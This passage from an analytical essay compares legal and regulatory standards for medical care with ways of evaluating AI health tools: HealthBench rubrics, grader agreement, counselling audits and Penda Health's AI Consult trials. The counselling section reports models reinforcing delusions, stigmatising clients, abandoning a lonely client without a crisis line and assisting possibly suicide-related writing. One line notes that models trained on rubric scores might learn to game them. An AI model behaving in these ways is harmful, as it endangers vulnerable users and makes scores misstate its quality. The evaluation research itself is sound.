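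Moving towards the average does not necessarily improve care, since the national custom may be wasteful or out of date. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, therefore looked at hospital records for signs of better or worse care. They found evidence that quality improved where the new rule raised the standard for doctors, and it did not appear to fall where the rule arguably allowed lower quality. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, the improvements included fewer injuries to mothers and fewer preventable complications in areas where care had been poor.

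These findings are hard to reconcile with the editorial's point that doctors know little about the law. Hospitals, insurers and medical schools may have passed the new expectations on to doctors who never read a court decision. The states also chose when to change their rules, so something else that changed at the same time could have contributed to the results. Even so, Frakes's results are the best evidence here that the content of a process standard affects care. Increasing liability under the same standard has not shown such a consistent benefit.

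### Guidelines as a defence

If the legal benchmark changes practice, written guidelines might reduce defensive medicine by making the benchmark clearer. Hall gives this as one argument for letting doctors use guidelines in their own defence under section 6(b) of the Restatement. Maine tested a stronger version in the 1990s with a law that made following a guideline a defence. Emergency doctors there often X-rayed the necks of car accident patients, even those who were alert and had no neck pain or neurological signs. One of Maine's guidelines specified when an X-ray was needed.

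Mello and Kachalia report in *Medical Malpractice* (2016) that the guidelines covered only an estimated 3 to 4 per cent of medical practice in the state. After five years, insurers had reported only one claim in which a doctor invoked a guideline. Defence lawyers had worried that juries would see a doctor who relied on a checklist as less caring than one who described exercising judgement.

The law could still have worked by reassuring doctors. An evaluation compared childbirth in Maine before and during the project, and compared Maine with Vermont and New Hampshire. Caesarean rates fell among participating doctors, but they fell at least as much in the comparison groups. Participating doctors improved more at following the guideline for a baby in distress, though the evaluators did not check whether babies' outcomes improved. These doctors also kept better records of following the guidelines,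 which we would expect from the multitask problem whether or not care improved. Only a quarter of Maine's doctors thought the project had reduced defensive medicine, and one in five said it had changed how they practised.

Maine's other specialties provided even less evidence. GAO's *Maine Practice Guidelines* (1995) explains that investigators could not measure any effect on defensive medicine, partly because the state's main insurer stored its data in six incompatible systems. Florida's version covered only caesarean sections, and 20 per cent of obstetricians joined.

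Kachalia and colleagues (2014), in *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety*, reviewed 266 old claims in Oregon and concluded that a safe harbour would have changed the result in the doctor's favour in only 1 per cent of them. Ubel (2014) puts this at three claims, and adds that 14 others would probably have gone against the doctor because the harm came from departing from a guideline. Those 14 results would have changed only if patients could use the guidelines too.

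Mello and Kachalia give two reasons why the safe harbour would have helped so few doctors. Guidelines applied to only about 15 per cent of all 907 claims, even counting every guideline in the national database, and doctors who had followed an applicable guideline had usually won anyway.

The possible benefit to patients was larger. When a guideline applied, doctors had followed it about half the time. Becker's ASC's *Medical Malpractice Safe Harbor Better for Patient Safety Than Physician Liability* reports that reviewers thought 63.1 per cent of the injuries in the remaining claims could have been avoided if the doctor had followed the guideline. Ubel counts 41 such injuries, including some to patients at high risk of blood clots who did not get preventive medication.

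The reviewers knew that all these patients had brought claims, so outcome bias may have led them to judge too many injuries avoidable. They also saw no patients who did well after a doctor departed from a guideline. Even if all 41 injuries were avoidable, the study cannot show that legal protection would have made doctors follow the guidelines. The finding that a safe harbour would have changed few claims is more reliable, so doctors who already follow guidelines have little reason to expect much from such a law.

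### Process measures and hospital deaths

Outside the courts, process standards for hospitals take the form of statistics called process measures, such as the share of eligible heart attack patients who receive aspirin. Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, began publishing them in the 2000s. Clinical trials had already shown that many of the measured treatments save lives, so one might expect hospitals with better scores to have fewer deaths.

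*Hospital Quality for Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Bradley, Herrin and colleagues, 2006) used records from 962 American hospitals to study heart attack care. It compared each hospital's scores on measures such as how often it gave aspirin and how quickly it reopened blocked arteries with its death rate within 30 days of admission. After death rates were adjusted for how ill the patients were, the measures together explained only 6 per cent of the variation between hospitals.

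In the same year, Peterson, Roe and colleagues reported a stronger link in *Association Between Hospital Process Performance and Outcomes Among Patients With Acute Coronary Syndromes*. Their study covered about 65,000 patients with heart attacks or unstable angina at 350 hospitals. In the quarter of hospitals that followed guidelines least often, 6.31 per cent of patients died in hospital, compared with 4.15 per cent in the quarter that followed them most often. After risk adjustment, each 10-point rise in a hospital's adherence was associated with 10 per cent lower odds of death.

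Both results can be true. Explaining 6 per cent of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24, so hospitals with better scores tend to have fewer deaths, but with many exceptions. The scores therefore predict a particular hospital's death rate poorly, even if the measured treatments work. They also become less informative as hospitals improve. Mant and Hicks imagined one hospital that gave nobody the proven treatments. If two hospitals instead give aspirin to 94 and 97 per cent of patients, their deaths will differ mostly for other reasons.

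Peterson and colleagues' result may also overstate the effect of the measured treatments, because hospitals that reliably give aspirin may also have more experienced nurses and respond faster when a patient's heart stops. In *Relationship Between Medicare's Hospital Compare Performance Measures and Mortality Rates* (2006), Werner and Bradlow found that the 30-day death rate for heart attack patients was only 0.6 percentage points lower at hospitals at the 75th percentile on process measures than at those at the 25th. That difference is six lives per thousand patients, which is valuable if better process caused it but too small for process scores to identify the best hospitals.

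A process measure can also make care worse. Medicare and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, measured how often patients with pneumonia received antibiotics within four hours of arriving. Studies of older patients' records had linked early treatment with fewer deaths. But a doctor may need more than four hours to tell pneumonia from heart failure or another cause of breathlessness, so a hospital could protect its score by giving antibiotics to everyone who might have pneumonia, including patients who turn out not to have it.

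*Misdiagnosis of Community-Acquired Pneumonia and Inappropriate Utilization of Antibiotics* (Kanwar, Brar and colleagues, 2007) compared patients at one hospital before and after it began following the rule. The share who received antibiotics within four hours rose from 54 to 66 per cent, but the share of emergency doctors' pneumonia diagnoses that proved correct fell from 76 to 59 per cent. The measure left out people who received antibiotics they did not need, so the score could improve as diagnosis got worse. Medicare later extended the limit to six hours and eventually dropped the measure.

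### Risk adjustment and surgeon report cards

Judging hospitals and surgeons by their death rates avoids having to decide which steps in care are right, but a surgeon who accepts sicker patients will have more deaths. Risk adjustment is meant to correct for this. Statisticians use past records to estimate each patient's chance of dying, based on factors such as age, kidney disease and heart function. They add up these chances to get the number of deaths expected if an average surgeon had treated the same patients, then divide the actual number of deaths by the expected number. Multiplying the result by the overall death rate gives the surgeon's risk-adjusted rate.

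Suppose two surgeons each perform 200 bypass operations in a state where 2.5 per cent of bypass patients die. Surgeon A has 160 patients with a 1 per cent risk and 40 with a 10 per cent risk, while all of Surgeon B's patients have a 1 per cent risk.

| | Actual deaths | Crude death rate | Expected deaths | Risk-adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 5 | 2.5% | 5.6 | 2.2% |
| Surgeon B | 3 | 1.5% | 2.0 | 3.75% |

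Surgeon A looks worse than surgeon B until the rates are adjusted for risk, but the adjustment can only use what is in the records. If A's 40 sicker patients are frail in ways that nobody recorded, and their real risk is 20 per cent, a surgeon of average skill would lose 9.6 of A's patients. The model would still predict only 5.6 deaths, giving that surgeon a risk-adjusted rate of 4.3 per cent. She could improve it by turning frail patients away. Chance could also easily reverse the order of the two surgeons, because each has only a few deaths.

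New York began publishing risk-adjusted death rates for bypass surgery in 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in 1992. Hannan, Kilburn and colleagues reported in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (1994) that New York's risk-adjusted death rate had fallen by 41 per cent between 1989 and 1992.

Part of that fall may have come from changes in what hospitals recorded. Green and Wintfeld (1995), in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*, found that the recorded share of New York bypass patients with chronic lung disease rose from 6.9 to 17.4 per cent between 1989 and 1991. Some of the increase could reflect better records or sicker patients. But every added diagnosis raises the expected number of deaths, so a surgeon's adjusted death rate can fall even if the surgeon saves no additional lives.

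In a survey that Schneider and Epstein published in 1996, 63 per cent of Pennsylvania's heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients. Among cardiologists, who refer patients for surgery, 59 per cent said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients.

*Is More Information Better?* (2003), by Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, looked for the effects of this. It used Medicare records for all older patients admitted with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, because counting deaths only among surgical patients would miss anyone a surgeon had turned away. It compared New York and Pennsylvania with other states. After the report cards began, surgeons in the two states operated on healthier patients. More patients had surgery overall, but the increase was among the less ill, and sicker patients fared worse. The paper concluded that the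 report cards had reduced patients' welfare, at least in the short run.

Dranove and colleagues' data ended in 1994, so their study can't show whether surgeons adapted later. Not all the records point to avoidance. In *The Effects of New York's Bypass Surgery Provider Profiling on Access to Care and Patient Outcomes in the Elderly* (1998), Peterson, DeLong and colleagues found no increase in New Yorkers leaving the state for surgery. They also found that death rates after bypass surgery fell faster in New York than nationally. Those rates count only patients who had an operation, so they don't rule out Dranove and colleagues' finding that patients as a group did worse. In a 2018 Cochrane review of publishing performance data, Metcalfe and colleagues judged the evidence too weak to guide policy.

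### Medicare's readmission penalties

Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program adds a financial penalty to an outcome standard. Congress created it in 2010, and since October 2012 it has cut payments to hospitals where more patients than expected are readmitted within 30 days of discharge. It first covered heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. A hospital can now lose up to 3 per cent of its basic Medicare payments for inpatient care.

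A hospital can reduce readmissions by checking medicines before discharge and phoning patients at home. It can also reduce them by treating returning patients in the emergency department or keeping them under observation, neither of which counts as a readmission. A patient who dies at home does not count as a readmission either. A lower rate therefore does not by itself show that care has improved.

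Readmissions fell after Congress created the programme, but the risk-adjusted figures probably exaggerate the improvement. Medicare began accepting more diagnoses on each electronic claim at about the same time, so patients looked sicker in the claims data and the number of expected readmissions rose. Ody, Msall and colleagues estimate in *Decreases in Readmissions Credited to Medicare's Program to Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated* (2019) that this change accounts for roughly half of the apparent fall in risk-adjusted rates for the targeted conditions.

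The more serious dispute is about deaths. Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, studied about eight million hospital stays. Deaths within 30 days of discharge rose beyond the earlier trend among patients with heart failure or pneumonia, but not among heart attack patients. For heart failure, this meant about one extra death for every 400 patients discharged. Most of the increase was among people who had not been readmitted, which is consistent with hospitals turning away patients who needed to be admitted.

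In the same year, Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues examined similar Medicare records in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After Hospitalization*. They also found that deaths after discharge rose among patients with heart failure or pneumonia, but the rise had begun before the programme. They found no change in its pace when Congress announced the penalties or when Medicare introduced them, and concluded that the programme had not increased deaths.

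Both teams had to guess what would have happened without the penalties, and their answers depend on how they extended the earlier trend. The mix of patients was changing too. If hospitals stopped admitting milder cases of heart failure, the patients they did admit would be sicker on average, and a larger share would die even with the same care. Risk adjustment can correct for this only if the records show how much sicker they were.

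Gupta (2021), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, instead compared hospitals that expected a penalty with those that had less reason to expect one. He found that the penalties accounted for about two-thirds of the fall in readmissions and reduced deaths among heart attack patients. Hospitals improved care, but they also became more selective about which returning patients they admitted. His finding on heart attack deaths does not settle the argument about heart failure and pneumonia, the two conditions for which Wadhera and colleagues found an increase in deaths.

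## Evaluations that grade AI replies against expert criteria

Most tests of AI in care roles apply a process standard, in which experts judge what the system wrote without tracking what happens to patients afterwards. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, started from a review of 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models and examined the 789 that at least nominally concerned treatment. In 89 per cent of those, the correct answer came from guidelines or human opinion. Only 16 were reusable tests of treatment based on what had happened to real patients.

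Developers can run these evaluations before release, when a bad reply harms nobody, and easily repeat them on every new version. A study of rare harm, by contrast, can need tens of thousands of patients. Graders also can't be biased by the outcome, because a test conversation has none.

### How HealthBench scores a reply

The best-known test of this kind is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, each ending with a user message that the model must answer. Each conversation has its own rubric of expert-written criteria, each worth points. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a rival test, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, with a median of 11 per conversation.

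*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes how HealthBench scores replies. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with positive points for things a good reply does and negative points for mistakes. Another model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria the reply meets. The score is the sum of the points for those criteria divided by the total positive points available, and a negative score becomes zero.

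Suppose physicians write five criteria for the man with crushing chest pain, and GPT-4.1 grades four replies. The full reply does everything right. The short one reads "This could be a heart attack. Call an ambulance now." The delaying one discusses his heart at length but tells him to see his doctor in the morning. The careless one tells him it is indigestion, though it asks whether he is breathless.

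| Criterion | Points | Full | Short | Delaying | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance now | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Explains that this may be a heart attack | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Tells him not to drive | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Asks about breathlessness or sweating | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Tells him it is indigestion | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| **Total out of 25** | | 25 | 16 | 15 | −6 |
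| **Score** | | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0 |

A reply to a man who may be having a heart attack gets the same score whether or not he is having one. A short reply could save his life and one that delays him could lead to his death, yet the two can score almost the same. Donabedian warned about vital errors like this one. He also objected to arbitrary weights, and *GAPS* (2025) makes the same objection, noting that HealthBench gives no transparent reason for ranking one criterion above another.

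Rubric writers can reduce the problem by deducting points for an omission as well as withholding them. In one of Ravichandran and colleagues' examples, a clinician asks about a patient with haemophilia who is bleeding into a joint and whose blood pressure is falling. Their company's assistant earned 7 points for mentioning fluids but missed 8 because it gave no dose for the clotting treatment. Because it did not say to call for help, it missed another 10 points and then had 10 deducted. Its total was −3 out of 25, which was scored as zero. A similar penalty would cut the score of the delaying reply to the man with chest pain from 0.60 to 0.20.

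Other tests weight their criteria or set a minimum number that a reply must meet. In *WHBench* (2026), which covers women's health, a reply gains 6 points for passing one safety criterion and loses 5 for failing it, but loses only 1 for a formatting mistake. *ClinConsensus* gives no credit to a reply that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria. That rule excludes replies that cover too little, but a long reply could still earn credit by meeting many minor criteria while missing the vital one.

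Averaging scores across conversations can hide dangerous replies. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that leading models' average HealthBench scores doubled within a year, but that worst-case performance was a third lower and models remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information.

### Whether the graders agree

OpenAI checked GPT-4.1's grading by having physicians judge some of the same replies. It found that the model agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Kaul and Khurshid looked more closely at 5,105 replies that GPT-4.1 and two physicians had each checked for factual errors.

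| | GPT-4.1 found no error | GPT-4.1 found an error |
|---|---|---|
| Both physicians found no error | 3,175 | 221 |
| The physicians disagreed | 1,050 | 208 |
| Both physicians found an error | 246 | 205 |

From these counts, the two physicians agreed 75 per cent of the time, and GPT-4.1 agreed with an individual physician 79 per cent of the time. But graders who pass most replies will often agree by chance. Corrected for chance, agreement comes to about 0.26 between the physicians and about 0.24 between GPT-4.1 and a physician, both well below the 0.42 that reviewers of malpractice claims reached for diagnosis.

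GPT-4.1 was also lenient, passing 55 per cent of the replies in which both physicians found an error (246 of 451). Kaul and Khurshid point out that nobody knows who was right, since the data contain no source of truth except the physicians' opinions. GPT-4.1's accuracy could in principle be anywhere from 66 to 100 per cent. Both extremes are unlikely, but agreement alone can't narrow the range.

Whether a reply contains any factual error is an unusually broad question. Graders should agree more easily on whether a reply tells someone to call an ambulance. *ExecRubrics* (2026) cites earlier assessment research in which vague criteria led raters to interpret rubrics inconsistently or rely on general impressions. The low agreement on factual errors therefore probably understates how well GPT-4.1 grades more specific criteria.

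### Newer scores, and physicians' scores

HealthBench's 2025 scores are out of date, and later ones depend a good deal on who reports them. On a subset of 1,000 hard conversations, Ravichandran and colleagues reported a score of 0.68 for their company's assistant, compared with 0.46 for GPT-5 and 0.42 for the later GPT-5.2.

In 2026 OpenAI introduced *HealthBench Professional*, which covers tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT. At least three physicians wrote and revised each rubric. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores out of 100.

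| Source of the replies | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

On both tests, the company that reported the results also made the top-scoring product. OpenAI did, however, include difficult cases. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, notes that about a third of the conversations came from physicians trying to expose the models' weaknesses. OpenAI also selected conversations that were difficult for its own models, which should have lowered their scores.

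The physicians scored surprisingly low even though they had unlimited time and internet access. Length may partly explain this. The experts who answered *WHBench*'s questions wrote 94 words on average, while models typically write 200 to 500, and a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. In the chest pain example, a doctor who wrote the short reply would lose 9 of the 25 points without putting the man in danger. Doctors also usually work with patients they can examine, and almost nobody grades that work against a detailed list of criteria.

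Still, grading physicians on the same test is worthwhile. Without their score, a reader might take the AI's 59 out of 100 as evidence that it falls well short of competent practice. Malpractice law requires only competent care, which may score well below 100 on a rubric.

OpenAI's October 2026 safety report for its GPT-6 models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, covers HealthBench and a newer test, MentalHealthBench. More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop the newer test, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). It includes everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies.

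### Audits of AI counselling

General health tests provide little evidence of how an AI system would perform as a therapist. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 610 of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations concerned mental health. Two studies from 2025 instead compared AI counselling with the norms that govern human therapists.

*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore et al., 2025), a study led from Stanford University, tested whether models such as GPT-4o could maintain a good therapeutic relationship. The models expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions and responded inappropriately to some common and critical conditions, for instance by encouraging delusional thinking. Larger and newer models did the same. Moore and colleagues concluded that language models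 should not replace therapists. One of their reasons would apply however well a model scored, because they think the bond between therapist and client requires human characteristics, such as having an identity and something at stake.

For *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (2025), Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues spent 18 months observing seven peer counsellors trained in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people re-examine unhelpful thoughts. The counsellors wrote instructions for versions of GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 to follow CBT principles, and tried the instructions on themselves in 110 sessions. Three licensed psychologists then reviewed 27 simulated sessions, in which a model wrote the next reply at various points in real, published counselling conversations.

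The researchers grouped the problems into 15 ethical violations and linked them to professional codes, chiefly that of the American Psychological Association (APA). One client felt that her father wished she had never been born. The psychologists thought that the model had reinforced this belief and that a CBT therapist would have helped her question it. In another session, a client wrote about feeling lonely and depressed. The model replied that it could not help and suggested talking to a professional or a trusted person, but gave no crisis line number, which one psychologist called abandonment.

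The psychologists also criticised models for applying CBT too rigidly, for example by repeatedly labelling quite different thoughts as "black-and-white thinking". Those replies might have scored well on a checklist of CBT techniques. Expert reviewers can notice this kind of failure even if no criterion covers it.

Some professional norms are hard to transfer to AI. The reviewers regarded "I understand" as deceptive when a model wrote it, although the same words might help a client when a human therapist says them. Whether the phrase is acceptable therefore depends on who says it as well as on its effect on the client. The study did not estimate how often each violation occurs or whether human counsellors commit fewer.

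Most of the models in both studies are now old. The closest thing to an update is a different test, published in August 2026 by Transluce, an AI research group. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 versions of models released between May 2024 and July 2026. Automated judges looked for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Every model talked to the same users, so the differences between models reflect their conduct and not who asked for help.

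The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36 per cent of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 per cent for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. Moore and colleagues' finding that newer models were no safer is therefore out of date on delusions, although a model that reinforces them in a third of such conversations still has a serious problem.

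Models still have difficulty with subtler cases. Transluce found that recent models would still help with creative writing when details suggested that it might be about the user's own suicide. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a similar pattern in tests by the company Mpathic, where six models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases. Experts also know less about how best to reply in such cases. Only half of Transluce's 14 behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the other half are exploratory.

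### When better care breaks the rules

Expert criteria can penalise good care that departs from accepted practice. Kaul and Khurshid examined the criteria in *HealthBench Professional* that concern clinical facts or decisions, and traced about 86 per cent of them to a passage in a guideline or similar document. The large studies they cite found that doctors follow guidelines only about 55 to 60 per cent of the time. Some of those departures are mistakes, but Kaul and Khurshid also cite evidence that doctors may follow guidelines less closely when treating their own relatives, which could mean they are tailoring care to the patient.

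One example is a real 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen feet who struggled to take all her medicines. Given her case, OpenEvidence, an AI tool that cites guidelines and other authoritative sources, recommended increasing the diuretic she took for the swelling and adding two drugs. Her doctor had realised that another of her drugs, diltiazem, was causing the swelling. The doctor successfully treated both the swelling and her heart condition by replacing diltiazem and reducing the diuretic, without adding anything else. A rubric taken straight from the guidelines could have scored OpenEvidence's recommendation above the doctor's treatment.

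Swelling is a known side effect of diltiazem, so other doctors could have recognised that doctor's reasoning as sound before anyone knew how the patient fared. This is a better argument for the plan than the patient's recovery. One recovery is weak evidence, and doctors are more likely to publish cases that went well. The physicians who write a rubric could include a criterion for the doctor's reasoning, but only if they think of it beforehand.

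*GAPS* instead generates its criteria automatically from authoritative guidelines and the evidence behind them. This makes the criteria more consistent and easier to trace, but also ties them more closely to guidelines that may be out of date. The risk grows if developers train models on rubric scores, since a model might learn to avoid good advice that the rubric's writers did not anticipate. Kaul and Khurshid add that grading against human opinion makes it hard to recognise an AI system that is better than any human expert.

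### One reply and a course of care

HealthBench grades a single reply, but a therapist may need several sessions to learn what troubles a client. Some newer tests cover longer exchanges. Mpathic's suicide test uses role plays of 10 to 15 turns. In MindEval (Sword Health, 2025), one model plays the patient and another plays the clinician. A third model grades the whole conversation on five criteria based on APA guidelines for clinical supervision.

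Researchers can also grade AI on the scales they use for human therapists, which allows a fairer comparison between the two than tests that only AI systems take. Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, reports on research that did this and found that chatbots displayed remarkable empathy but struggled to adapt CBT techniques consistently to the individual.

Even a whole session is a small part of a treatment that may last for months, and a simulated patient can't recover or get worse. People also don't always follow advice. The full reply would still score 1.00 if the man with chest pain read it, decided to see whether the pain passed, and died before morning.

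## Randomised trials of AI in care

To find out whether AI helps patients, researchers have to follow them, and in the fairest studies they randomly assign patients to care with or without AI. Researchers have studied a tool called AI Consult this way twice, looking at both the quality of clinicians' work and what happened to their patients.

Penda Health, which runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. As an officer fills in a patient's electronic record, the tool checks it in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concern, yellow marks an alert the officer can choose to read, and red interrupts the officer until they acknowledge it. Officers can still reject the advice in a red alert.

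### Fewer errors in the records

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits to 15 of Penda's clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the AI tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After a month for clinicians to get used to it, those with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it.

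The published figures imply that about 29 per cent of visits with the tool had a diagnostic error, compared with about 35 per cent of visits without it. The figures for treatment errors were about 49 per cent with the tool and 57 per cent without it. Yet when Penda phoned patients about a week later, roughly 96 per cent of those who answered said they felt better. A strict process standard would therefore fail about half of this care, while an outcome standard based on how patients felt would pass nearly all of it.

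The physicians often disagreed about whether a record contained an error. Their chance-corrected agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29, about the same as for the physicians who checked HealthBench replies for factual errors. Random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups, so it does not explain why the AI group did better. A more serious problem is that the physicians saw only the records. By the end of the study, clinicians with AI Consult wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others. A clinician who asks about allergies but doesn't write down the answer can look careless.

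The tool had little effect until Penda pushed clinicians to use it. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4 per cent lower in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. Managers then coached clinicians and told them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40 per cent to 20 per cent. Tracking this measure could have led clinicians to satisfy the software rather than help patients, but the physicians on the panel also found fewer errors.

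The effect on patients was unclear. Among patients who answered the phone, 3.8 per cent in the AI group and 4.3 per cent in the other group said they were not feeling better. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 38 per cent of patients answered. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

Patients were less likely to seek care outside Penda if a physician judged their medicines inappropriate (7.9 per cent) than if the physician judged them all appropriate (12.3 per cent). Unnecessary prescriptions may have reassured the first group. A regulator that judged clinics by how many patients went elsewhere could therefore reward bad prescribing.

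### The trial that followed patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports another test of AI Consult, run between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical help but had no role in the research.

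An expert panel reviewed 2,000 consultations and again preferred the records written with AI. The odds ratios were 1.74 for an appropriate diagnosis, 1.68 for a comprehensive note and 1.71 for an appropriate treatment plan. An odds ratio of 1.7 means that if half the ordinary records met a standard, about 63 per cent of the records written with AI would.

Officers' actions changed much less than their notes. Among patients with a fever, 42 per cent in the AI group and 46 per cent in the control group received the right antibiotic treatment, which sometimes meant no antibiotic. There was also no clear change in the use of malaria drugs, or in how often officers diagnosed and treated high blood pressure or malnutrition in children. Some of these groups were too small to rule out a moderate improvement. But spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it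 cost to run the model.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40 and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officer's decision was justified in only 284 cases. The tool therefore usually met a process standard, while the officers usually did not. That may be a harsh judgement of the officers, whose consultations lasted a median of 11 minutes.

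Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after their visit to assess outcomes, without knowing which group each patient was in. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and dying. It also included missed diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions, so even this outcome measure depended partly on experts' judgement of the care.

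Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0 per cent). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, so the trial did not show a clear difference.

### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

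AI looks slightly worse in the raw figures but better after adjustment, most likely because the two groups were split differently across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic saw 23 per cent of the AI group but only 9 per cent of the control group, while the Pipeline clinic saw 2 per cent of the AI group and 13 per cent of the control group. If treatment fails more often at Zimmerman regardless of who provides it, the raw comparison is biased against the AI group.

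A different mix of patients can reverse a result, as in the earlier comparison of mild and serious cases. This invented example has two clinics.

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 7 of 1,000 (0.7%) | 20 of 2,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 67 of 3,000 (2.2%) | 60 of 3,000 (2.0%) |

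Patients do better with AI at both clinics, but AI looks worse overall because two-thirds of its patients are at the clinic where failure is more common. The trial's statistical model largely removes this problem by comparing officers within the same clinic. It also accounts for differences between officers, so one busy officer with unusual results has less influence.

Imbalances like this are common when researchers randomise about a hundred clinicians instead of thousands of patients. The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, although it depends on the statistical model being right. The estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it seems because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

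### Whether AI Consult passes

AI Consult does fairly well by a process standard. Experts approved of most of its urgent advice and preferred the records that officers wrote with it, though it didn't clearly improve prescribing.

Agweyu and colleagues' best estimate is that the tool led to five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Because that range includes no difference, the tool has not yet met a standard that requires it to make patients better, though the result is reassuring if it only has to avoid making them worse.

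The incident-rate standard that Diamantis proposed for AI would be awkward to apply here. If we treat each failure as an injury, the rate for both groups combined is 2.1 per cent. AI Consult's raw rate of 2.2 per cent is above that, so it would fail the standard, but it would probably pass after adjustment. A company's liability could depend on which statistical method the court accepted.

One possible reason better-rated care did not clearly lead to better results is that the improvements don't matter to patients. Officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so some of the better records may show what the AI wrote rather than what the officer did. The lack of change in prescribing supports this. Many patients would also have recovered anyway. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair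 Denniston, one of the researchers, says that even meaningful improvements in reasoning may make little difference to patients whose conditions get better without treatment.

It is also possible that patients benefited, but by too little for the trial to detect. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2 to 1 per cent. Confirming a 23 per cent reduction in the odds would require about 40,000 patients, based on the sample-size formula used earlier and the trial's own allowance for clustering. Penda's clinics already had regular audits and feedback, which left less room for improvement. Some officers in the control group may also have learned from using AI Consult in the earlier study, which ended four days before the trial began.

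Finally, the benefits may appear after 14 days. Treating high blood pressure, for example, prevents strokes years later, but officers with AI did not diagnose or treat it more often, so the trial gives little reason to expect that benefit. More accurate records could still help the next clinician who sees the patient.

The most likely explanation seems to be that AI had a small benefit the trial could not confirm, and that part of the improvement in ratings came only from fuller notes. The adjusted estimate favours AI, but the prescribing results make it hard to believe that care improved as much as the records did. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, called the findings "reassuring but also sobering".

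### When the public uses a chatbot

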